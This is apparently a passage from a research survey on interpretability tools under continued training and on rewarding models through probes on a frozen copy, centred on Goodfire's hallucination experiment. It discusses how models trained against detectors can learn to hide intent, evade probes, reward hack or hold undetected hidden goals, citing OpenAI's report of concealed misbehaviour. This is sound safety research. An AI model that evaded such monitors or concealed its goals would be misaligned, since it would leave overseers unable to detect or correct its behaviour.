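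How well an SAE transfers can depend on how developers change the model, even when the changes are nominally the same size. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested existing SAEs after removing weights from the target model. In Gemma 3 1B, the SAE left 1.1% of the variation in activations unexplained before pruning. This rose to 2.4% after Wanda, a pruning method that considers activations as well as weight size, removed half the weights. Removing the smallest half of the weights instead raised it to 7.7%, and the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. Pruning differs from further training, so these results may not apply there.

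*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) followed SAEs through five rounds of further model training. In each round, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B were trained on text that their previous version had written. For comparison, copies of the models received the same amount of training on real text. By the fifth round, Pythia's next-token loss on real text was 0.75 nats higher than its copy's, and Gemma's was 0.38 nats higher.

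An SAE from before this training became steadily worse at describing the Pythia models trained on their own text, relative to the comparison models. In Gemma, the effect depended strongly on the layer and was largest in the deepest layer tested. These results don't show how quickly an SAE becomes outdated under ordinary training, because the measure subtracts any change in the comparison models.

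Fine-tuning the SAE at each round mostly restored its reconstruction. To explain why, Gupte and colleagues analysed a simpler linear autoencoder, for which the cost of using an outdated dictionary is:

staleness = error of the old dictionary − error of the best new dictionary

Suppose activations have a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the dictionary can represent only one direction. It represents the first, leaving an error of 1. If training swaps the two variances, the old dictionary has an error of 4, while a refitted one would have an error of 1. The staleness is the difference, 3, which refitting can remove.

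But better reconstruction didn't fully restore the usefulness of individual features. In Pythia, probes that used only the one, two or five most relevant features remained worse after fine-tuning. Probes that used all the features recovered, so the information was still there but spread across more features.

The linear analysis shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature is 1 when a text mentions a country and another is 1 when it mentions a language. An equally accurate dictionary could rotate these two numbers by 45 degrees:

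| Text mentions | Original features | Rotated features |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A country | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| A language | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Both versions allow perfect reconstruction, and a probe that adds the two rotated numbers can still detect a country. But neither number is enough by itself, because the first is zero for "neither" as well as "both", and the second is the same for a country as for a language. After refitting an SAE, researchers would therefore need to check their old feature descriptions as well as its reconstruction error.

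Another option is to describe only what further training changed. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared a maths model with 7 billion parameters to a version trained to reason at length. At each layer, they kept the original MLP and trained a transcoder, T, to add the difference:

MLP_original(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

The original model's top token differed from the reasoning model's 39.2% of the time. Replacing everything except the original model's MLPs with the reasoning model's parts reduced this to 28.5%. Adding the transcoders reduced it further, to 13.6% with an average of only 0.1 active features per token at each layer and to 9.2% with an average of 10. This imitates the reasoning model more faithfully than either baseline, but the original MLPs remain as hard to interpret as before.

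Researchers can also prepare for changes in a model by training one dictionary on several versions of it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary for a base model and its fine-tuned version. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied a similar idea to the weights that Pythia-160M uses to predict the next token. An SAE trained on the final version failed on early versions. A dictionary trained across versions worked on both the early and final versions, but it needed additional parameters for each one.

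### Keeping an approximation up to date

None of these studies tests a complete maintenance routine, but they suggest what one would require:

1. Measure the approximation's error on ordinary text and on several kinds of unusual text, and set a limit for each.
2. Repeat the measurements on fresh text at every checkpoint, including text related to the latest training.
3. Make the same changes inside the target and the approximation, and compare the effects.
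4. Retrain the approximation when any error exceeds its limit, then check its feature descriptions again.

Different kinds of text need separate limits because an average can hide a serious failure. If the limit on the average loss gap is 0.15 nats, an approximation with a gap of 0.10 on 98% of the text and 1.50 on the other 2% passes, because its average is about 0.13. That 2% may matter most if it consists of attempts to obtain dangerous information.

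The fresh text must also differ from the text used to retrain the approximation. Otherwise, a transcoder could pass by memorising repeated inputs, as in Olah's example.

Frequent retraining could take a lot of compute. Retraining a cross-layer transcoder from scratch after each of ten updates to a 9-billion-parameter model would take more than 38,000 hours on one H100 chip, based on Ameisen and colleagues' estimate. Starting from an existing dictionary may take less compute. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) found that transferring an SAE from a smaller model could halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model. The savings could be larger between checkpoints of the same model, which are probably more alike than models of different sizes, but this experiment didn't test that.

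Developers may also want to keep the outdated SAE. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) leaves an SAE unchanged while fine-tuning the target model, then uses changes in the SAE's feature activations to identify what the training altered. A retrained SAE would be less useful for this because its features might also have changed.

### When an imperfect approximation is enough

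No approximation matches its target perfectly, but one that fails some of these tests can still help people discover something true. How faithful the approximation needs to be depends on what they want to use it for.

An approximation used only to generate hypotheses can be fairly inaccurate, as long as researchers test the hypotheses on the model it approximates. Hu and colleagues used their adapters to find features linked to words such as "wait", which reasoning models write when they hesitate. Suppressing those features in the reasoning model itself shortened its answers with only a slight loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the features affect hesitation, even though the adapters don't reproduce the model exactly.

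An approximation can explain which part of a prompt influenced a model's answer only if its attributions match the model's on similar prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to identify the sentence in a passage that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words and 29% for guessing. On the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time. An auditor could therefore rely more on Qwen's explanations when a single sentence strongly supports Qwen's answer.

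To change a model's behaviour, developers can use an approximation that follows different steps from the target, but they need to show that the change works in the target and doesn't harm unrelated abilities. Avoiding such harm may be difficult if many tasks share the same components, as Li and Subramani found.

Monitoring a model for rare, dangerous behaviour requires knowing the detection and false alarm rates for the current checkpoint. A low average error is weak evidence about either rate, because the behaviour may make up a tiny share of the test data.

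The most demanding use of an approximation is to claim that a model lacks some property, such as a hidden goal. If the approximation shows no sign of the goal, the model may not have it, or the approximation may have left it out. Researchers could estimate how often approximations leave out such goals by deliberately giving models hidden goals and checking whether the method finds them. Even if the method found the goal in all of 20 such models, its true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and goals that arise in ordinary training might be harder to find.

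## Rewarding a model through a probe on a frozen copy

A probe that detects when a model is making something up can warn people not to trust the answer. Developers could also use the probe in training by rewarding the model for text that the probe scores well. Many people in AI safety fear that this would teach the model to evade the probe, making the probe useless as a warning.

### What a detector selects for

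In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Under this rule, developers may train a model on its output, but never on the method that produced the output or on what an interpretability technique finds when they examine that method, because they need the technique to notice when the model is misbehaving.

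Suppose a model cheats in 20 out of 100 attempts at a task, and a detector flags 18 of those 20 (90%) with no false alarms. If training eliminated everything the detector flagged, 2 of the remaining 82 attempts would involve cheating, or about 2%, and the detector would catch neither of them.

What happens after that depends on whether cheating gets more reward than honesty. If it does, and undetected cheating becomes 1.5 times as common relative to honest attempts in each round of training, there will be about 115 cheating attempts for every 80 honest ones after ten rounds. If it doesn't, cheating's share will stay at about 2%.

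This kind of training can make models harder to read. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reported that penalising "bad thoughts" led models to hide their intent, while most of the misbehaviour continued.

A forum post from March 2026, *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, accepts Yudkowsky's point but argues that some methods do much less damage than others. It favours reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes several attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the detector starts out accurate, nearly all the attempts that escape a penalty are ones where the model behaved well. In the example above, the model was honest in 80 of the 82 attempts that escaped, so training would mostly reinforce honesty.

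Both arguments fit the same numbers. Yudkowsky's argument is about the remaining bad behaviour, all of which the detector now misses, while the post's is about the much larger amount of good behaviour that training reinforces. The post's author concedes that the argument from good behaviour would probably fail for a superintelligent model that was working out how to subvert the detector.

### Goodfire's experiment

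Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested a version of this in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They wanted to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model makes up, in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google. Checking facts is slow and expensive, so it is hard to reward a model directly for getting facts right.

The researchers used a dataset of about 20,000 questions that call for long, factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the claims in Gemma's answers and checked them with web searches. The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's judgments, and used them as follows:

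1. A localisation probe finds each claim in an answer.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If the probability is high enough, the model gets a separate prompt asking whether it wants to maintain, retract or correct the claim. It chooses one and writes a short passage.
4. A reward probe estimates the probability that the passage dealt with the false claim properly. There is one reward probe for retractions and another for corrections.

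On answers kept out of its training, the classification probe gave a randomly chosen false claim a higher score than a randomly chosen supported claim 94% of the time. Each reward probe did so 88% of the time.

The reward for each passage was a product of three scores:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma judged legibility and relevance by reading the text. If legibility scored 1.0, relevance 0.9 and the probe 0.8, the reward would be their product, 0.72. Gibberish with a perfect probe score would therefore get almost no reward. Because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, the researchers added a constraint that pushed the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

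Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,064, so $3,818 would have paid for only three steps.

### What the frozen copy prevents

The reward probes didn't read the activations of the model in training, which researchers call the student. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the student's text. If y is the text, h₀(y) is the copy's activations and p is the probe, the probe score is

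r(y) = p(h₀(y))

Leaving out the other two scores, RL changes the student's weights, θ, in the direction

average of r(y) ∇ log π_θ(y)

Here π_θ(y) is the probability that the student writes y. The update makes each text more or less likely according to its score. It contains no gradient of r, because neither the copy nor the probe depends on θ.

In one example the researchers selected, the student called Babe Ruth a 12-time World Series champion, then corrected this to seven. Suppose it had instead repeated the false number, and the copy's activations had a value of 0.9 along a direction for doubtful claims. The student could learn to represent its own doubt along a different direction, but the frozen copy's value for the same sentence would still be 0.9, so the student would have to write something else to get a better score.

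The new text may still be false. The probes learned from activations that reflect the information Gemma has learned, so a falsehood to which Gemma assigns high confidence could score well. Training could also lead the student to use features of writing, such as a confident tone or an unusual name, that reduce the copy's uncertainty. Prasad and colleagues show a failed correction that scored 0.785. If the probe's probabilities are accurate, about one in five passages with that score should be bad, so a single failure isn't alarming. It would be a problem if training led the student to write mostly bad passages that still score this well.

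One of their results suggests that the original Gemma rarely wrote passages that wrongly received extremely high scores from the probe. They had it write up to 256 passages about each hallucination, then used the reward probes to choose one. The success rate kept rising with the number of passages, and at 256 it was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma scored its own passages in writing. If 1% of passages had wrongly received extremely high scores, the chance of having at least one among the candidates would have been 28% for 32 passages and 92% for 256, so choosing from more passages would eventually have made the results worse. But the original Gemma had never been trained against the probe, so the student could still have learned to write such passages during training.

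A frozen copy also has no access to the student's internal state, which matters more for deception than for hallucination. The copy stores nearly as much information about Babe Ruth as the student does, so a probe on it can detect many of the same false claims. But if the student acquired a hidden goal during training, the copy wouldn't have that goal, and the probe could detect it only from signs in the text.

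### Where the 58% comes from

With the full system running, the number of hallucinations fell by 58%, according to Gemini. For every 100 hallucinations by the original model:

- The trained model avoided 10 by default, without any help from the probes.
- It avoided another 35 because the system inserted its corrections and retractions into the answer as it was writing.
- The corrections and retractions themselves resolved another 13, after subtracting any harm they did.

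The other 42 remained. Someone who used the trained model without the probes would get only the 10% reduction. Even that seems to be a side effect, because training rewarded the model for dealing with false claims rather than for avoiding them.

The largest part comes from a correction's effect on the rest of the answer. After a correction, the model doesn't build on the original mistake, and it may also become more cautious. Much of this benefit doesn't require training. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting the untrained model's passages produced a 24.9% reduction of this kind. The untrained model's overall reduction was comparable to the 31% that the trained model achieved when its passages stayed outside the answer. That leaves about 27 of the 58 percentage points for RL and a final step in which the model wrote 32 versions of each passage and the reward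 probes chose among them.

Relying on Gemini's judgments also weakens the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues evaluated the results with the same prompts and tools they had used to label the probes' training data. If Gemini consistently mislabeled one kind of false claim as true, the probes could learn the mistake, the student could earn rewards for making such claims, and the evaluation would show an improvement. The researchers checked many of the labels by hand for such errors.

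### What else changed

The trained model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it did not reduce its hallucinations by saying less. With corrections inserted, the average fell to 59.1, a drop of about 7%, which is too small to explain a 35-point reduction. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers and chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

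The trained model also matched the original's average score on ten standard benchmarks, at 63.4%. The largest change was on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where its score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The full test has about 14,000 questions, so a 2-point fall is probably not just noise. Goodfire overlooks this result when it reports "no degradation on standard benchmarks" in its summary. A small loss of knowledge matters here because the training was meant to make the model more factual.

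The benchmarks may also have missed other losses. In this evaluation, the original Gemma scored 23.3% on MATH, where Google reported 83.8%, and 72.3% on GSM8K, where Google reported 94.4%. Because the evaluation captured so little of the model's ability in maths, it is weak evidence of whether training reduced that ability.

Some changes appeared only in the complete system. Repeated or severe corrections occasionally made an answer break down, which Prasad and colleagues attribute to the model being in situations unlike its training data.

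### Did the probes still work?

After training, the researchers ran the probes on the trained model itself. With corrections inserted into the answers, the monitoring probes had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. They remained useful as a monitor, but for every 100 hallucinations, they missed 44 and wrongly flagged about 10 claims that were fine.

These figures don't show whether training made the monitoring probes worse. The earlier 94% measured how well the classification probe ranked claims Gemini had already identified, while precision and recall describe both monitoring probes together at one threshold. Training also never rewarded the student for lowering the monitoring probes' scores, so there was little direct pressure to evade them.

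The reward probes are a better test because training did optimise for their scores. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 passages, first with activations from the original model and then with activations from the trained one. The passages chosen each way corrected and retracted almost the same shares of hallucinations. The test used one random seed, so we don't know how much the result would vary between training runs.

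The student gained nothing by changing its representations, because the probe read a frozen copy of the model. The experiment therefore doesn't really compare changing representations with changing behaviour, though Goodfire takes the result as evidence that changing behaviour is "far easier than changing representations". The result does suggest that RL didn't disturb the representations much by accident.

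It also doesn't rule out texts that mislead the probes. The trained model started as the same model as the copy, so a passage that fooled the probe on one would probably fool it on the other, and the results would still match. Gemini also detected fewer hallucinations, which is better evidence that the probes weren't misled. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model might learn to evade the probes with further optimisation. It was trained for only 360 steps, although Goodfire says this amounted to billions of tokens.

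### Four ways to use a detector in training

In the comments on the post *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, its author ranks four designs by how promising they seem, including the frozen copy. The table lists them in that order, from least to most promising.

| Design | What training can change to get a better score | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients pass through the probe | The activations that the probe reads | A small shift in the activations hides the behaviour |
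| The probe rewards the model it reads | The text, and indirectly the activations | The model learns to produce text or internal states that the probe misreads |
| The probe reads a frozen copy | The text | The model learns to write text that the copy misreads |
| Beliefs and rewards train separately | What the system values, but not its beliefs | The system comes to favour plans that the detector already misses |

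In the first design, developers add the probe's score to the loss, so the gradient shows exactly how to change the activations to lower that score. The behaviour may depend on many parts of the model, but the probe reads only one direction, and training can rotate that direction slightly much more easily than it can change the behaviour.

In the second design, each text's score is only a number, so training has no such directions to follow. But because the same weights produce both the text and the activations, an update might happen to make some misbehaviour harder to detect, and RL would then reinforce that misbehaviour. The post cites an experiment on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in which this design worked very well and made the probe only slightly less accurate.

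Another forum post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends experiments on all these designs. One commenter there disagrees with the ranking and thinks RL could be worse than passing gradients through the probe, because the gradients would mostly defeat that one probe, while RL might change the model's reasoning in ways that many probes miss. A reply points out that the reward models developers have long used in RL are very similar to probes on a model's last layer, and that they don't seem to have ruined interpretability. The post lists as an open question how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients.

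Developers could also retrain the probe regularly so that it keeps up with the model. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* predicts that this would make training more effective but describes it as more worrying than using a fixed probe. If a model learns to evade a fixed probe, researchers may still be able to train a new one that works. If it has to evade a series of new probes, it may end up with representations that no probe of that kind can read. A commenter replied that evading one probe doesn't show that evading the next will take anything more complicated, since the model might just move the information to another direction each time.

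### Separating beliefs from rewards

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models, but argues that the human brain does something similar without the obvious failure. A person can feel distress just because they believe a faraway friend is suffering. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to particular activity in the person's learned model of the world, much as a probe would.

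In his account, this works because beliefs and desires are in different parts of the brain and learn in different ways. Beliefs change when predictions turn out to be wrong, and desires change in response to rewards. As a simplified model, he suggests treating desires as a linear function of beliefs:

value = w·b

Suppose b has two numbers, one for "my friend is suffering" and one for "I am at home", and w is (−5, 1). If both are true, b is (1, 1) and the value is −4. Rewards can change w, but only evidence about the friend can remove the distress by setting the first belief to 0. The detector affects the reward, but no gradient from the reward changes what the detector reads.

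A few days after the Goodfire paper appeared, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the system already has two plans for deceiving people, and the detector catches only one. Learning beliefs would not create or favour the undetected plan, but if the system happened to try it and was rewarded, it would use that plan more often. The system might also find the undetected plan gradually if plans that partly evade the detector earn partial rewards. Byrnes still considers this design much less clearly doomed than the usual one, because rewards can't directly rewrite the system's beliefs.

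With the correction, the arithmetic of the earlier example applies again, in which 2 of the 20 cheating attempts escaped the detector. Separating beliefs from rewards keeps reward pressure from making the detector outdated, but it can't protect against blind spots the detector had from the start. Byrnes thinks people have such blind spots too. In the comments, he suggests that people who find certain social reactions overwhelming learn to direct their attention to avoid triggering those reactions, even though they still understand what others feel.

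A frozen copy offers part of the same protection, since rewards can't change the copy that the probe reads. But the detector in Byrnes's design reads the beliefs the system uses, which continue to be updated by new evidence, while a frozen copy is a separate model that gradually goes out of date.

Language models don't have separate parts for beliefs and desires, as far as anyone knows. A commenter suggested using gradient routing, which restricts certain updates to chosen weights, to make rewards from a detector change only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter wasn't sure that such weights exist, or that developers could create them without making the model less competitive.

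### Removing a direction from the gradient

Researchers can also use interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that learns maths from text written in pirate slang. Goodfire used an SAE to break down the gradient from such text. For each feature, it calculated how closely the gradient aligned with the feature's direction, weighted this by how active the feature was, and averaged the results over the text. This turned up features for pirate speech and many others, including one for encouraging language.

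The obvious way to learn the maths without the slang is to remove the pirate directions from the gradient. If g is the gradient and v is a direction of length 1, the new gradient is

g′ = g − (g·v)v

Goodfire says this will eventually fail, because the model will find another way to express the concept. To see why, suppose a model's tendency to talk like a pirate is the sum of two numbers, h₁ + h₂, which starts at 0, and the value that best fits the training text is 1. The loss is (h₁ + h₂ − 1)²/2.

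| Method | h₁ after training | h₂ after training | Pirate tendency in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Remove the h₁ direction from the gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 1 to h₁ during training, then take it away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the h₁ direction does not change the model's behaviour. It moves the whole tendency into h₂, so a probe on h₁ would wrongly indicate that the model had learned no slang.

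Goodfire's essay includes no experiment to support this claim, but Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Persona Vectors*. They trained models on data that encouraged unwanted traits, such as sycophancy, and found a direction in the activations for each trait. In one test, they added a penalty for moving the activations along that direction. The penalty was less effective than their steering methods, and they suspected that the model had learned to represent the trait in other directions.

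That result fits Goodfire's claim but doesn't prove it. The explanation for the result was only a suspicion, and penalizing activations isn't the same as removing part of a gradient. The penalty might also have been too weak, or the direction might have captured only part of the trait from the start. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could train a new probe for the trait on the finished model and see whether it finds a different direction.

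One steering method in *Persona Vectors* resembles the last row of the table. It adds the unwanted trait's direction to the activations during training but not afterwards, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn the trait itself. Goodfire describes the general principle as "not fighting backprop", meaning that a training method shouldn't work against what the model is learning from the data. This is harder than the toy case suggests, because there the added value is exactly what is needed to fit the data.

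How much a model resists an intervention also depends on the training data. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that an intervention has to be very robust if the model can do well only by breaking it. If the data also fits another lesson, the intervention just has to make that lesson easier to learn. When all the training text is in pirate slang, the model has no good alternative to learning the slang. But a model trained on examples of bad code could learn either to write bad code or to be malicious in general, so a fairly weak intervention might be enough to prevent the general malice.

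### Training with some tools and testing with others

If developers use interpretability in training, they will still want a way to check the result. Goodfire proposes using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute, so they might include SAEs and transcoders. Testing happens less often, so it can use slower methods, such as LatentQA or AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model.

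The proposal depends on the two sets of tools missing different cases. In the earlier example, 2 of 20 cheating attempts escaped the detector that developers used in training. A second detector that also catches 90% of cheating would catch 1.8 of those 2 on average if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but neither if both detectors missed the same cases. Goodfire recognises that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information, so a model that evaded one might evade the others too. The company therefore has more hope for methods that can express more complicated descriptions.

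A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* raised a different objection. If a model's behaviour looks suspicious, developers can check its written reasoning, and if they have trained on that, they can check its activations. If they have trained on the activations too and the warning signs disappear, they may have no independent way to tell whether the model improved or learned to hide. The commenter expects companies to use any technique that helps their products unless somebody proves that it causes hiding, and thinks companies should instead have to prove that it doesn't. The post's author replied that interpretability includes many techniques, which may not all fail together, and that it isn't yet a reliable enough test for anyone to assume it should always be protected.

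Keeping interpretability out of training doesn't remove the selection entirely, either. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* considered a company that trains new models until one passes its tests. Let p_c be the probability that a model is misaligned and the tests catch it, and p_u the probability that it is misaligned and they don't. The model that finally passes is misaligned with probability

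p_u/(1 − p_c)

If p_c is 25% and p_u is 5%, the formula gives 6.7%. On this view, training with interpretability is the better choice only if it produces undetectably misaligned models less than 6.7% of the time. The post's author objected that a model can behave well in some situations and badly in others, so it isn't simply aligned or misaligned. The formula also assumes each new model is independent of the last. If developers adjusted their methods after every failure, the true figure could be higher or lower.

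*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, another forum post, suggests doing this kind of training last, because a model that went on to learn new abilities might relearn its bad behaviour in a form that is harder to detect. Developers would test the version from before the interpretability training, trust the final version no more than that one, and release both. The detector would not have influenced the earlier version's training, but tests on that version couldn't reveal a problem that the last stage of training had introduced.
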